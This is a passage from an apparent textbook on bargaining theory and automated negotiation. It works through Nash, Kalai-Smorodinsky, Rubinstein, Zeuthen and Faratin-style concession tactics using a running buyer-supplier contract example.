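In both regions of the example, each agent can get at most 1, so the line is the diagonal. It leaves the first region at (0.75, 0.75) and the second at about (0.77, 0.77), so agent 2 gains from the expansion. In the supply negotiation with lotteries, the largest possible gains are 8 for the buyer and 7.5 for the supplier. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is to sign A with probability about 0.19 and B otherwise. Each side gets about 59% of its largest possible gain, and the supplier does a little better than under Nash's rule.

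Monotonicity has a drawback, though. Suppose a new regulation forbids every outcome in the larger region that gives agent 2 more than 0.8. The agreed point (0.77, 0.77) is still legal, but agent 2's largest possible gain has fallen to 0.8, so the line tilts and the solution moves to about (0.91, 0.73). Agent 2 is worse off because of a ban on outcomes that the rule would not have selected.

Nash defends independence by arguing that if two negotiators would settle on a certain bargain from a large set, they should be willing to agree beforehand to ignore some of the other bargains. They would then be bargaining over a smaller set and should reach the same result. This argument is persuasive if the parties start with the large set and narrow it themselves, but less so if they only ever had the smaller set, because agent 2 may then have no good alternative to point to when asking for a concession.

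Nash added a different argument for independence in 1953, describing it as a kind of localisation in which the solution depends only on the nearby edge of the feasible set. As talks narrow, negotiators compare a proposed deal with small changes to it rather than with distant alternatives. Those who have nearly settled on B may well be discussing a slightly earlier delivery date, and not what the supplier would get from C.

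Nash's solution can also be derived without the disputed axiom. *Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions* (1997) studies negotiations over several issues and proves that Nash's solution is the only one that satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance, a monotonicity condition that applies issue by issue, and agenda independence, which roughly means that the way the parties organise the issues doesn't affect the result. Someone who rejects the disputed axiom may still accept these. But the paper also shows that the solution depends heavily on which axioms are chosen. If a solution has to be efficient, symmetric and unaffected by all four procedures the paper considers, the only candidate is the rule that maximises the plain sum of utilities.

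### The largest sum, and offers that cannot be mixed

In the supply negotiation, contract A has the largest sum. The usual objection to maximising the sum is that it violates scale invariance. Doubling every number in the supplier's column leaves the supplier's preferences unchanged, but the totals for A, B and C become 17, 19 and 20, so the rule selects C instead of A, the supplier's worst contract. The Nash products all double, so B still has the largest. Gerding and colleagues point out that maximising the sum makes sense only where one can compare utilities between people.

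Most negotiating programs can't apply Nash's theorem directly either, because they choose from a finite list of offers and the protocol has no lotteries. The proof then fails, because rescaling the gains so that B is at (1, 1) moves A to (2, 0.4), whose sum is 2.4, and the square no longer encloses the feasible set. The axioms can even contradict each other. If the only two offers have gains of (4, 1) and (1, 4), symmetry requires equal gains, but the parties can get those only by signing nothing, which violates Pareto optimality. A program can still pick the offer with the largest product, as in the table above, but Nash's four axioms no longer justify that choice.

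*Nash bargaining theory when the number of alternatives can be finite* (Mariotti, 2005) extended Nash's theory to finite lists of offers. Dave de Jonge, an automated negotiation researcher who wrote the textbook *Introduction to Automated Negotiation* (2025), took a different approach. His max-sum solution picks the offer with the largest total utility. He assumes that each agent plays both roles equally often, as the buyer in half of its negotiations and the supplier in the other half.

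De Jonge illustrates the idea with two programs. Each decides in advance whether to aim for offer X or offer Y, whichever role it has. His payoffs follow if X is worth 10 to the program in the first role and 2 to the program in the second, Y is worth 4 and 6 respectively, and disagreement is worth nothing. If both aim for X, each gets 10 half the time and 2 half the time, an average of 6. If both aim for Y, each averages 5.

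Suppose program 1 aims for X and program 2 for Y. When program 1 has the first role, each program insists on its own favourite and both get nothing. When they swap roles, each proposes the other's favourite. If they toss a coin to decide which offer to sign, program 1 gets 4 on average and program 2 gets 7. Averaged over both roles, program 1 gets 2 and program 2 gets 3.5.

| | Program 2 aims for X | Program 2 aims for Y |
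|---|---|---|
| **Program 1 aims for X** | (6, 6) | (2, 3.5) |
| **Program 1 aims for Y** | (3.5, 2) | (5, 5) |

If both programs aim for the same offer, that is a Nash equilibrium whichever offer it is, but both do better with X. For any list of offers, two programs that always settle on the same one each average half of its total utility, so both prefer the offer with the largest total. Choosing the offer with the largest Nash product would instead give Y, whose product is 24, against 20 for X.

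The weak point is the step from "both prefer X" to "both aim for X". If a program thinks the other is equally likely to aim for either offer, its expected payoff is 4 from aiming for X and 4.25 from aiming for Y. X is the better choice only if each program is fairly confident that the other will reason the same way.

The assumption about roles also limits where the solution applies. It suits a tournament in which every program plays each scenario from both sides and the organisers average its scores, which also puts the two columns on a common scale. But a company that is always the supplier would sign A every time, gain 2, and never get to make up for it as the buyer, so the solution doesn't suit it.

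### Predictions, recommendations and targets

It isn't obvious whether a bargaining solution is meant to predict what negotiators will do or recommend what they should do. Nash's 1950 paper suggests both, describing the solution as the "rational expectations of gain" of the two bargainers and calling the agreements they might reach "fair bargains". *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), which introduces bargaining solutions to computer scientists, treats them as normative guidelines for how people should divide a surplus. Gerding and colleagues similarly think the choice between solutions depends on a society's norms or on which axioms seem reasonable in a given setting.

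Nash's solution can be more convincing as a prediction than as a recommendation. Suppose two people divide 100 dollars, and neither gets anything if they disagree. If each person's utility equals the number of dollars they receive, Nash's solution gives them 50 each. If the second person is instead risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the dollars, the product of utilities, which Nash's solution maximizes, is largest when that person gets only 33.33 dollars. This is a plausible prediction, because someone who fears a breakdown may settle for less, but it is hard to defend as a recommendation, since being afraid of risk is no reason to deserve less money.

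As predictions, the axioms can be refuted. For example, two programs that sign E violate Pareto optimality. Experiments with people have not consistently supported any one of the solutions. Gerding and colleagues propose that a cooperative solution has little bearing on real bargaining unless some non-cooperative game leads to it. Under certain conditions, models of bargaining with explicit moves do lead to Nash's solution.

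Designers of negotiating programs have mostly used the solutions as targets. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein take Nash's solution as a reasonable outcome where it applies. Among the symmetric sets of rules that have a suitable equilibrium, they prefer those that lead agents to the deal with the largest product. Agents break ties by choosing the deal with the largest sum, and break any remaining ties at random. Zlotkin and Rosenschein needed a target for the whole negotiation because they were designing the rules for everyone.

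A program that serves only the buyer can't calculate this target because it doesn't have the supplier's utilities. If the supplier's utility from A were 4 instead of 3, the product for A would be 24 and the target would move from B to A.

Asking the supplier doesn't solve the problem, because the supplier can gain by lying. Suppose both companies report their utilities to a mediator, who picks the listed contract with the largest Nash product. If the supplier falsely reports a reservation value of 5.5, the product for B falls to 4 × 0.5 = 2, while the product for C is 1 × 2.5 = 2.5. The mediator then picks C instead of B, which raises the supplier's utility from 6 to 8.

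A program with both columns would still lack a strategy. Fatima, Kraus and Wooldridge (2014), in *Axiomatic analysis of negotiation*, judge the axiomatic approach less suited to designing negotiating agents than rules of thumb or game-theoretic models with explicit moves. A buyer's program that has computed that B is the Nash solution must still choose whether to propose B at once or open with A and come down to B later, and the axioms give no reason to prefer one opening to the other.

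## Negotiation modelled as a non-cooperative game

A non-cooperative model includes the offers that a bargaining problem leaves out. The theorist takes a protocol, lists everything each side could do under it, and looks for an equilibrium, in which no side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

### The protocol as a game

The players in the supply negotiation are the two programs. A history is the record of all moves so far, for example "the buyer proposed A and the supplier answered with D". For every history, the protocol determines whether the game is over and, if not, who moves next and with what options. The buyer moves on turns 1, 3 and 5 and the supplier on turns 2, 4 and 6. The buyer starts by proposing one of the five contracts. On each later turn, the player to move can accept the last offer or propose one of the five. Nobody can answer a proposal on turn 6, so the supplier's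 choice there is between accepting and letting the talks fail. If a history ends with an acceptance, each player's payoff is its utility from that contract. If all six turns pass without an acceptance, the payoffs are the reservation values, 3 and 1.

A strategy specifies a move for every history at which the player might have to choose. The buyer can face one history on turn 1, 25 on turn 3 and 625 on turn 5. It has five options at the first history and six at each of the others, so it has $5\times 6^{650}$ strategies, a number with 507 digits, in a negotiation over only five contracts. Nobody could check pairs of strategies one by one, so theorists reason about what an equilibrium must look like.

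### Three contracts, three equilibria

De Jonge proves that every offer that is both Pareto-optimal and individually rational is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, as long as there is enough time before the deadline for one program to propose the offer and the other to accept it.

To see why, call any such offer the target. Suppose each program plans to propose the target on every turn and to accept only offers worth at least as much to its own side as the target. If both follow this plan, they agree on the target at once.

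If the buyer changes its strategy while the supplier's program keeps to the plan, the two sides can only sign an offer that the supplier's program has proposed or accepted. Every such offer gives the supplier at least as much as the target does, and because the target is Pareto-optimal, none can give the buyer more than the target does. If they sign nothing, the buyer gets its reservation value, which is no more than the target gives it because the target is individually rational. The buyer therefore can't gain by changing its strategy. The same argument applies to the supplier, so the two plans form an equilibrium.

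The theorem covers A, B and C:

| Target | Contracts the buyer accepts | Best of these for the supplier | Contracts the supplier accepts | Best of these for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A (3) | all five | A (11) |
| B | A, B | B (6) | B, C, D | B (7) |
| C | A, B, C, E | C (8) | C, D | C (4) |

Contract D can't be an equilibrium outcome, because the buyer could refuse every offer and get 3 instead of 2. Contract E can be one only if a program turns down offers that are better for its own side. Under the plan in the proof, a buyer facing a supplier with target E would propose B, and the supplier would accept.

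So Nash equilibrium doesn't narrow the choice any further than von Neumann and Morgenstern did, and it even allows E, which they would have excluded. Predicting a single outcome requires a stricter test.

### Threats near the deadline

The equilibrium at C depends on the supplier refusing A, B and E on every turn, including the last. If the buyer proposes A on turn 5 anyway, the supplier can accept and get 3, or refuse and get 1. A supplier that wants utility will accept, whatever it had planned. The threat to refuse works in the Nash equilibrium only because the buyer gives in before the supplier has to carry it out.

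Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats, because each side's strategy must remain a best reply even after moves that would never occur in equilibrium. In a game with a known last turn, one can find it by working backwards. On turn 6, the supplier accepts any contract, since all five give it more than 1. On turn 5, the buyer can therefore get A by proposing it, so it rejects anything worse. On turn 4, the supplier can get nothing better than A by waiting, so it would accept any current offer. The same reasoning applies back to turn 1, and the companies sign A.

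If a seventh turn is added, the buyer has the last chance to accept, and it will take any contract except D. The supplier therefore proposes C on turn 6. Since it can count on getting C, it refuses everything it likes less, and the companies sign C. The extra turn raises the supplier's utility from 3 to 8 and cuts the buyer's from 11 to 4, though the contracts and both companies' preferences are unchanged. Neither version ends in contract B, which has the largest Nash product.

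The underlying reason is the power of the last proposer. Osborne's (2018) lecture slides on bargaining, *ECO2030*, start with the simplest case, in which player 1 proposes a division of a pie of size 1 and player 2 can only accept or reject it. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, player 1 demands the whole pie and player 2 accepts every offer. Player 2 has to accept even an offer of nothing because, if it rejected only that offer, player 1 would want to offer the smallest positive amount, and no such amount exists.

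De Jonge considers equilibria of this stricter kind hard to compute for realistic negotiations. One difficulty is that the deadline is often a clock time, so the number of turns depends on how quickly each program replies, and neither can determine in advance which of them will go last. If the buyer's program wrongly predicts that it will make the final proposal, it will insist on A, reject C, and end up with no deal.

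The calculation also needs both columns of the table, but the other side's column is usually private. The search can be very large too, because ten issues with ten possible values each make ten billion contracts, which the backward calculation has to search again for every turn. Gerding and colleagues similarly point out that the solutions of bargaining games assume common knowledge, meaning that each player knows the rules and preferences, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

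### Rubinstein's impatient players

Without a deadline, the backward calculation has no final round to start from. Rubinstein's 1982 model of two players dividing a pie replaces the deadline with impatience. In the version used here, each round of delay multiplies the value of a player's share by $d$, where $d$ is between 0 and 1.

Impatience alone doesn't reduce the number of Nash equilibria. With $d=0.9$, for example, both players can insist on a division that gives player 1 a share of 0.1 and player 2 a share of 0.9, and neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. But player 2's strategy includes a threat to refuse anything below 0.9. If player 1 offers 0.85 and player 2 refuses, player 2 can at best get 0.9 in the next round, which is worth 0.81 now, so player 2 would lose utility by carrying out the threat.

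Rubinstein proved that exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium remains. Rasmusen (2001) finds the original proof difficult and points to an easier one by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. In outline, let $M$ be the largest share that the first proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and $m$ the smallest. After a rejection, the game looks the same as at the start with the players' roles swapped, so $M$ and $m$ also bound the next proposer's share.

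A player who rejects an offer becomes the proposer and can get at most $M$ in the next round, which is worth $dM$ now. It will therefore accept any offer above $dM$, and the current proposer can be sure of at least $1-dM$. On the other hand, a player who rejects will get at least $m$ in the next round, worth $dm$ now, so it never accepts less than $dm$. The proposer then gets at most $1-dm$. (Making an offer that the other will reject doesn't help, because the proposer would then get at most $1-m$ a round later.) These two limits are

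$$m\ge 1-dM,\qquad M\le 1-dm.$$

Substituting the upper limit on $M$ into the left-hand inequality gives $m\ge 1-d+d^2m$, and so $m\ge 1/(1+d)$. Substituting the other way round gives $M\le 1/(1+d)$. Since $m$ can't be larger than $M$, both are equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+d}.$$

With $d=0.9$, the first proposer gets 0.526 and the second player gets 0.474. The second player accepts at once because it could get 0.526 by refusing and proposing next, but that is worth only 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474 today. The later rounds determine the first offer even though they never take place. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, calls the model "a beautiful example of the bite created by subgame perfection".

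The advantage of going first shrinks as the players become more patient, and at $d=0.99$ the first proposer gets only 0.503. Differences in patience have a larger effect. If the players' discount factors are $d_1$ and $d_2$, a similar calculation gives player 1, as first proposer, a share of $(1-d_2)/(1-d_1d_2)$. With $d_1=0.9$ and $d_2=0.8$ this share is 0.714. With the two factors exchanged it is 0.357, so player 1 gets the smaller part even though it proposes first.

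Impatience also weakens the effect of a deadline. If $n$ proposals remain before the talks end, the next proposer's share is $(1-(-d)^n)/(1+d)$. With $d=0.9$, the next proposer gets everything if one proposal remains, but only 0.1 if two remain. With 50 remaining the share is 0.524, and with 51 it is 0.529, so it hardly matters who will go last. In the supply negotiation, waiting did not reduce the value of a deal, so one extra turn would change the outcome even if there were a thousand turns before it.

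### What the unique answer requires

Rubinstein's result assumes that both players know the size of the pie and each other's preferences, including how patient the other is, and that each can rely on the other to reason the same way. It also assumes that they can divide the pie as finely as they like, which matters more than it might seem.

Suppose that the buyer and the supplier have no deadline, can choose only from the five contracts, and lose 10% of their gains over their reservation values with each rejection. Contracts A, B and C give the buyer gains of 8, 4 and 1, and the supplier gains of 2, 5 and 7. If both sides expect to sign A in the next round, the supplier accepts A now, because 2 today is better than 1.8 later. The buyer refuses B, because 4 today is less than the 7.2 from signing A a round later. A is therefore a subgame-perfect outcome. If both expect B, the supplier refuses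 A, since 2 is less than 4.5, and the buyer refuses C, since 1 is less than 3.6. C passes the same kind of check, so all three contracts remain subgame-perfect outcomes even when delay reduces the gains.

Even contract E can be the outcome again. Suppose both sides expect that if the supplier refused E, they would end up with A, but that if the buyer opened with B, the supplier would refuse and hold out for C. The buyer opens with E, and the supplier accepts because its gain of 4 beats the 1.8 it would get from A a round later. The buyer doesn't propose B because it would end up with C and a gain of 0.9 instead of 2. Every threat is credible, yet the companies sign a contract that both like less than B. If the protocol allowed lotteries between contracts, they would restore the fine divisions that Rubinstein's proof needs.

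The model also leaves out anything the players might do to each other while they disagree. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let a separate game determine the payoffs in each period of disagreement and show that the enlarged model can have several subgame-perfect equilibria. A buyer and a supplier who keep trading under an old contract while they negotiate a new one are in roughly this position. The buyer can pay late or the supplier can ship late while the other holds out, and what they expect from each other during the dispute affects the deal they reach.

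### From negotiation steps to the Nash solution

In 1951 Nash proposed that the steps of a negotiation could become moves in a larger game, and he carried this out in the 1953 version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. The research that followed is called the Nash program, the search for explicit bargaining games whose equilibria are the solutions of cooperative theory. Duman and Trockel trace it to the end of that paper's introduction, where Nash writes of the axioms and the negotiation model that each "helps to justify and clarify the other", in a passage that Serrano (2004) quotes at length in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*. Nash conceded there that no model can include every bargaining device. The theorist must restrict the process, but in a way that still lets each participant use the essential strength of its position.

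Nash's own model is the demand game. Each player names the amount it wants, without knowing the other's demand. If the two demands are compatible, both players get what they asked for, and otherwise both get their reservation values. (In the full version, the players first commit to threats, which determine what happens if the demands clash.)

This game has infinitely many Nash equilibria. If the players are dividing a pie of size 1, every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 1 is an equilibrium, such as 0.9 and 0.1. It is also an equilibrium if each player demands more than the whole pie, because both get nothing and neither can get more by changing only its own demand.

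To select one equilibrium, Nash smoothed the game by making the players slightly unsure about which demands are compatible. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' demands, measured as gains over their reservation values, and let $h(x,y)$ be the probability that the demands are compatible. Player 1 chooses $x$ to maximise $x\,h(x,y)$, and player 2 chooses $y$ to maximise $y\,h(x,y)$. The pair of demands that maximises $xy\,h(x,y)$ is an equilibrium. If player 2 keeps its demand, $y$ is constant, so player 1 can't raise $x\,h(x,y)$ without also raising the whole product, which is already at its maximum. The same is true of player 2. As the uncertainty shrinks, $h$ approaches 1 for compatible demands and 0 for all others, and the pair approaches the feasible point with the largest product $xy$, which is the Nash bargaining solution.

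This shows that one equilibrium leads to Nash's solution, but not that the others disappear, which depends on the kind of uncertainty. Suppose the size of the pie follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.05. A small increase in either player's demand lowers the probability that the demands are compatible by the same amount, but the player with the larger demand loses more if they are incompatible, so if the demands are unequal, either the larger one is too high or the smaller one is too low. In the only equilibrium, each player demands 0.459, and the demands are compatible about 95% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.01, each demands 0.488, and the demands approach one half as the uncertainty vanishes.

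If the size is instead equally likely to be anything between 0.95 and 1.05, many unequal equilibria survive. For example, demands of 0.6 and 0.35 form an equilibrium. Their total of 0.95 carries no risk, and beyond that total the risk rises so sharply that neither player gains by asking for more. Nash's result therefore requires the risk to increase gradually as well as to be small.

Another weakness of the demand game as a model of negotiation is that a player can't revise its demand after hearing the other's. Serrano quotes Nash's admission that the theory needs some means of "forcing the players to stick to their threats and demands once made". The alternating offers protocol needs less enforcement because only accepted offers are binding.

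### The limit of alternating offers

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected alternating offers to Nash's solution using two versions of the game. In one, the players want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other because each rejection might end the talks. Each version has a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, whose outcome approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible.

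The division of 100 dollars between a risk-neutral and a risk-averse person shows how this works. Let the whole sum be 1. Agent 1 values a share $x$ at $x$, and agent 2 values the remaining $1-x$ at $\sqrt{1-x}$. After each rejection, the talks end with probability $p$, and both then get nothing. Let $x$ be agent 1's share when agent 1 proposes, and $y$ agent 1's share when agent 2 proposes. Each proposer offers just enough to make the other indifferent between accepting now and taking the risk of going on:

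$$\sqrt{1-x}=(1-p)\sqrt{1-y},\qquad y=(1-p)\,x.$$

Writing $q$ for $1-p$, squaring the left-hand equation and substituting the right-hand one gives $1-x=q^2(1-qx)$, and therefore

$$x=\frac{1-q^2}{1-q^3}=\frac{1+q}{1+q+q^2}.$$

| Chance that a rejection ends the talks | Agent 1's share if agent 1 proposes first | Agent 1's share if agent 2 proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.857 | 0.429 |
| 0.1 | 0.701 | 0.631 |
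| 0.01 | 0.670 | 0.663 |
| approaching 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Agent 1's share in the limit is 2/3, which leaves agent 2 with the 33.33 dollars that the risk-averse person gets in Nash's solution. Agent 2 can still do better than agent 1 when $p$ is large and agent 2 goes first, as the table's first row shows.

The product of utilities appears in the limit because the two indifference conditions together imply that $x\sqrt{1-x}=y\sqrt{1-y}$. The proposals that agents 1 and 2 would make therefore have the same Nash product (about 0.383 at $p=0.1$). Agent 1's proposal gives agent 1 more than Nash's solution does, and agent 2's proposal gives agent 1 less. As $p$ approaches zero, the two proposals converge, and the only point they can both approach is the one between them where the product is largest. The argument does not depend on the square root, so it works for other utility functions too.

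It also works for the supply negotiation if lotteries between contracts are possible. Suppose a rejection ends the talks with probability 0.1, leaving the companies with 3 and 1. If the buyer goes first, it proposes a lottery that selects A with probability 0.40 and B otherwise; if the supplier goes first, the probability of A is 0.26. As the risk of breakdown falls towards zero, both probabilities approach 1/3, the probability of A in the lottery derived from the axioms.

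Binmore and colleagues state two conditions for this limit. The utilities must reflect the players' incentive to settle, and the theorist must choose the proper disagreement point. The utilities describe attitudes to risk if the incentive to settle is the risk of breakdown, and attitudes to delay if it is impatience. These two kinds of utility can lead to different divisions between the same two people.

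The disagreement point can make an even larger difference. Suppose two risk-neutral players divide a pie of size 1, and player 2 could earn 0.3 elsewhere. If a breakdown would leave player 2 with that 0.3 and player 1 with nothing, the Nash solution gives player 2 a share of 0.65. If instead no accident can end the talks, the players are only slightly impatient, and player 2 can leave for the 0.3 at any time, each gets about half. Player 2 can expect about 0.5 by staying, so the threat to leave for 0.3 is not credible and has no effect. Using 0.3 as player 2's disagreement payoff without considering how the talks might end could therefore overstate player 2's share by about 0.15.

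### How much the bridge carries

Theorists can now derive the Nash solution in two ways that share few assumptions. One starts from axioms such as symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives, without specifying proposals or deadlines. The other uses Rubinstein's model, which assumes neither of those two axioms. Serrano considers having both derivations the main benefit of the Nash program, because a solution deserves more attention if it can be reached from very different starting points. Unlike the axioms, the game also describes the sort of negotiation in which self-interested players would reach the solution.

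Showing that a solution is the equilibrium of some game does not make the solution right, because such a game is too easy to find. Suppose a marketplace operator announces that both companies will suffer an outcome worse than any contract unless both their programs name contract B. Naming B is then an equilibrium, but the operator could have obtained C by writing it into the same rule. Serrano calls this the trivial mechanism and notes that it works for any solution, so we learn nothing from it about the one it produces. A result in the Nash program is informative only if the game's rules are natural ones that someone might use for other reasons. Alternating offers meet this condition much better than the operator's rule does.

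Serrano is also reluctant to call such games the "foundations" of cooperative solutions, because the word suggests something robust. The detailed rules of a game are often fragile, as the extra turn in the supply negotiation illustrates. Serrano thinks the axioms better deserve the name. Gerding and colleagues come closer to the opposite view, but their requirement that some non-cooperative game lead to the solution is weak if the trivial mechanism can always satisfy it.

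Other natural protocols lead to other solutions. Serrano (2020), in *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program*, counts roughly 69 papers in the program from 2006 to 2020, and several of them derive solutions other than Nash's. Fiaccadori (2008) found that alternating offers lead to Nash's solution if disagreement does little harm, but to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if it does a lot. In Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn's (2015) model, the parties make claims. They reach Nash's solution if they can't revise their claims, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if they can revise them freely. Herings and Predtetchinski (2010) described a bargaining game whose outcomes don't approach any known solution.

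In alternate striking, one of the procedures in Serrano's survey, the two sides take turns crossing one of the five contracts off a list and sign the last one left. If the buyer starts, it can cross off D. The supplier then crosses off A, the buyer C, and the supplier E, which leaves B. Working backwards through all the possibilities shows that B is the only subgame-perfect outcome, whichever side starts. With the same preferences and full knowledge of each other, the two companies would therefore sign A under alternating offers with six turns, C under alternating offers with seven turns, and B under alternate striking.

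This variety is useful to a marketplace designer, who could choose the protocol that leads to the solution they want. Serrano suggests calling this work "bargaining design" and adds that procedures from the Nash program tend to be simple, which makes them easier to use than the more abstract constructions of general theory. But he warns that many of these procedures depend on the utilities that the players can reach, which a designer usually doesn't know. For example, the operator who wants to write B into the trivial mechanism needs both columns of the table to find that B has the largest Nash product. Serrano reports that theorists can rewrite many of the procedures to refer to physical outcomes, such as contracts, so that the rules don't depend on the players' preferences.

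Alternating offers and alternate striking already have this property, because their rules refer only to contracts and turns, but the players still need the information. At $p=0.1$, an agent 1 that wrongly believed agent 2 to be risk-neutral would ask for 0.526 of the pie when it could have had 0.701. Agents would not have to guess under rules that gave each of them one best strategy whatever the other did. However, Serrano cites a result by Mizukami and Wakayama (2020) that, among bargaining solutions that depend only on utilities, such rules can achieve only dictatorial ones, in which the same agent always gets its way.

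## How negotiating programs are designed and tested

The buyer's program cannot work out its first proposal from either branch of game theory. It would need the supplier's column to find the Nash solution or to reason backwards from the deadline, and Nash equilibrium alone does not rule out A, B or C. Some computer scientists have therefore turned to studying what rules a marketplace should set, a question for which the theory is more useful. Others have given up on optimal play and written rules of thumb, which they compare by experiment.

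### Designing the rules

In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein use game theory to design the rules of an interaction. They explain that other researchers had used it to decide how to program a computer for a given interaction.

They also think game theory fits computers better than it fits people, because the theory assumes that each player adopts a complete strategy before the game and follows it to the end. A program has to work this way, although people rarely do.

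Zlotkin and Rosenschein propose judging a protocol by five properties. It should be efficient, meaning above all that agreements are Pareto-optimal. It should be stable, so that once the designers have published a recommended strategy, no company gains by programming its agent differently. It should be simple, requiring little computation and few messages. It should work without a central decision maker, whose failure would stop the whole negotiation. It should also be symmetric, so that nobody has to decide which agent plays which role. The six-turn protocol in the supply negotiation is not symmetric, because the buyer speaks first and the supplier last.

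Efficiency in this sense is one of Nash's cooperative axioms, while stability is an equilibrium condition from non-cooperative theory. The two can conflict. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of two cars approaching an intersection. Each can tell from the other's lane where the other is going, but not how much getting through is worth to the other. If the agents declare this worth before they negotiate, and the declarations affect the deal, an agent may gain by lying, much as the supplier gained by misreporting its reservation value to the mediator. Zlotkin and Rosenschein analyse a strict and a tolerant mechanism for such cases, and find that the strict one is more stable but less efficient.

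### Zeuthen's rule

One protocol for negotiating programs is monotonic concession. Both agents make a proposal in each round. After the first round, each agent may either repeat its last proposal or make one that is better for the other agent. The agents reach a deal when one of them offers the other at least as much as the other's own proposal would give it. The negotiation fails if neither agent concedes. Each agent therefore has to decide when to concede and by how much.

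A rule that the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen published in 1930, two decades before Nash's axioms, answers both questions. It compares how much risk of a breakdown each side can bear. Let $x_i$ be agent $i$'s own proposal, $x_j$ the other agent's proposal, and $d_i$ agent $i$'s reservation value. Agent $i$'s risk limit is

$$r_i=\frac{u_i(x_i)-u_i(x_j)}{u_i(x_i)-d_i}.$$

The numerator is what the agent loses by giving in, and the denominator is what it loses if the talks fail. The fraction equals the highest probability of breakdown at which insisting is no worse for the agent than giving in. The agent with the lower probability concedes just enough that the other agent has to concede next. If the two probabilities are equal, both agents concede.

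In the supply negotiation, the buyer opens with A. The supplier opens with C, since D is not individually rational for the buyer.

| Round | Buyer's proposal | Supplier's proposal | Buyer's risk limit | Supplier's risk limit | Who concedes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 7/8 = 0.875 | 5/7 = 0.714 | Supplier |
| 2 | A | B | 4/8 = 0.5 | 3/5 = 0.6 | Buyer |
| 3 | B | B | | | Agreement |

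The companies sign B, the contract with the largest Nash product, and this is no accident. Each risk limit equals 1 minus the gain from the other's proposal divided by the gain from one's own. If we write $g_i$ for agent $i$'s gain over its reservation value, the buyer's limit is lower exactly when

$$g_1(x_2)\,g_2(x_2)>g_1(x_1)\,g_2(x_1).$$

So the agent whose proposal has the smaller Nash product always concedes. In round 1 the products are 16 for A and 7 for C, and in round 2 they are 16 for A and 20 for B. Harsanyi pointed out this connection between Zeuthen and Nash in 1956.

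The rule gives a program a definite move in every round, which Nash's axioms don't. But each program has to calculate the other side's risk limit as well as its own, and a small mistake can prevent a deal. Suppose the buyer's program overestimates A's value to the supplier as 4 instead of 3. In round 2 it calculates the supplier's limit as 2/5 = 0.4, below its own 0.5, and waits for the supplier to concede. The supplier's program has the correct values and waits for the buyer to concede. The talks fail, although both programs have followed the same sensible rule.

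### Conceding without knowing the other side

In *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents* (1998), Faratin, Sierra and Jennings designed programs that need no such figures. Their model came out of work on a business process at British Telecom, in which a customer asks for a quotation for a network. The customer service department's agent has to get the customer's credit checked, and several outside agents offer this service. The department's agent negotiates with them over price, quality, completion time and the penalty for breaking the contract.

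An older method could calculate an optimal contract for such a case if both sides disclosed how they scored each issue. Faratin and colleagues object that competing companies want to hide their scoring, that the agents don't know whether any acceptable deal exists, and that the method ignored deadlines. The first objection alone rules out the method, since "it is not possible to optimize an unknown function". The researchers therefore look for deals that the other side will accept and that score as well as possible for the program's own side.

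**Concession over time.** In the simplest tactic, the program's offer depends only on how much time has passed. Suppose a buyer is willing to pay any price between $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$ and has a deadline $T$. At time $t$, its program offers

$$p(t)=p_{\min}+\alpha(t)\,(p_{\max}-p_{\min}),\qquad \alpha(t)=\kappa+(1-\kappa)\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets the first offer, and $\beta$ sets the shape of the curve. Faratin and colleagues call a tactic with $\beta$ well below 1 "Boulware", and one with $\beta$ well above 1 "conceder". If the range is 10 to 20 dollars and $\kappa=0$, halfway to the deadline the program offers 10.31 with $\beta=0.2$, 15 with $\beta=1$, and 18.71 with $\beta=5$. With all three values, it offers 20 at the deadline.

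**Limited resources.** A shortage of resources, like a shortage of time, can put pressure on a program to concede. A buyer talking to many suppliers can be firm with each of them. Faratin and colleagues model this with $\alpha=\kappa+(1-\kappa)e^{-n}$, where $n$ can be the number of agents negotiating with the program. With $\kappa=0$, a buyer with three suppliers goes 5% of the way from its minimum to its maximum price. If two suppliers drop out, it goes 37% of the way.

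**Imitation.** A program under little pressure can copy the other side's concessions to avoid being exploited. Suppose a supplier cuts its price from 20 to 18 after the buyer's program has offered 9. If the program imitates proportionally, it multiplies its own offer by 20/18 and offers 10; if it imitates in absolute terms, it raises its offer by the same 2 and offers 11. Other versions average over several of the opponent's moves, or add a small random amount so that the two sides don't get stuck in a pattern. None of these methods works until the opponent has made at least two offers.

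A program can also mix these tactics. If the time curve gives an offer of 9.20 and imitation gives 10, a program that weights the time curve three times as heavily as imitation offers 0.75 × 9.20 + 0.25 × 10 = 9.40. The weights may change during the talks, for instance shifting from imitation towards the time curve as the deadline approaches.

To decide whether to accept an offer, the program first works out the offer it would make next. If the other side's offer is worth at least as much to its own side, it accepts. Otherwise, it sends the new offer. Because the program demands less as time passes, it can accept an offer that it would have rejected earlier.

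The time curve can also set a target for a program's utility as a whole. In the supply negotiation, let the buyer's target fall from 11 to its reservation value of 3 over the six turns, and the supplier's from 9 to 1. Each program plans to propose the contract with the lowest utility that still meets its target. With $\beta=1$ on both sides, the talks go as follows:

| Turn | Program | Target | Planned proposal | Move |
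|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer | 11 | A | Proposes A |
| 2 | Supplier | 7.67 | C | Rejects A, proposes C |
| 3 | Buyer | 8.33 | A | Rejects C, proposes A |
| 4 | Supplier | 5 | E | Rejects A, proposes E |
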